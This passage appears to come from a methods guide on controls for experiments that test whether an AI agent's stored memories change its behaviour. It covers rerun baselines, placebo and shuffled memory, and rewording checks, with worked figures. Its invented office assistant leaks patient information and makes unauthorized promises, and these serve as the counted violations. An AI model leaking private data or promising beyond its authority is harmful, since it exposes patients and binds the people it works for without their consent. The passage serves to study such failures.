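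If $b$ successes become failures and $c$ failures become successes in $n$ pairs of episodes, the success rate falls by $(b-c)/n$, while the share of outcomes that change is $(b+c)/n$. With three colors, replacing the color turned 19 successes into failures and 12 failures into successes in 193 pairs. The success rate fell by 3.6 points, although 16.1% of the outcomes changed.

Rerunning an agent on a hosted model under identical conditions usually changes some outcomes. Two no-memory runs of the invented assistant would differ on about 5 of the 100 tasks, even if both had 10 violations. Luo and colleagues had the same problem in another robot test, where replaying identical instructions changed about 27% of the outcomes, so they examined the decisions made before the robot moved. In 401 cases, the smallest change and a different record of the same fact altered no decisions, while a record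 of a different fact altered all 401. A simple scripted reader made these decisions from carefully prepared records, so the result shows what the test looks like when a system does use the stored fact, but it is little evidence of how often learned memories would pass.

For an agent with written notes, the equivalent of a minimal change is to reword a note without changing its meaning. If replacing "two times a day" with "twice a day" in a note changed the office assistant's leaks as often as naming a different patient did, the experimenters could not attribute the changes to the patient's name.

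### Matching the control to the objection

Each control answers a different objection to the claim that stored memories changed an agent's behavior.

| Objection | Control |
|---|---|
| The result would have changed in any new run | Rerun baseline |
| The memory tools or instructions caused the change | Blank memory, with tools and instructions left in place |
| Any added text would have had this effect | Placebo memory of the same length and format |
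| Any realistic notes would have had this effect | Shuffled memory of the same length |
| The agent reacts to any change in its memory, whatever the facts | Minimal changes, and rewordings compared with changed facts |

Few studies need all five. The invented comparison of 22 violations with unguarded memory and 10 without memory covers all 100 tasks, so it needs a rerun baseline only if the experimenters also report which tasks memory broke. If they do, they can use three of their five no-memory runs to classify the tasks and the other two as the baseline, without any extra runs.

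The experimenters could check whether added text explains some of the 12 extra violations by filling the assistant's memory with notes about printer supplies and parking that match the real notes in format and length. Suppose five such runs average 11 violations and vary as much as the no-memory runs. The added text would then account for 1 extra violation (95% interval about −1.3 to 3.3), and the content of the real notes would account for the other 11.

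This placebo arm needs five more runs. The experimenters can skip it for leaks they can trace to the stored notes, but would need it for unauthorized promises.
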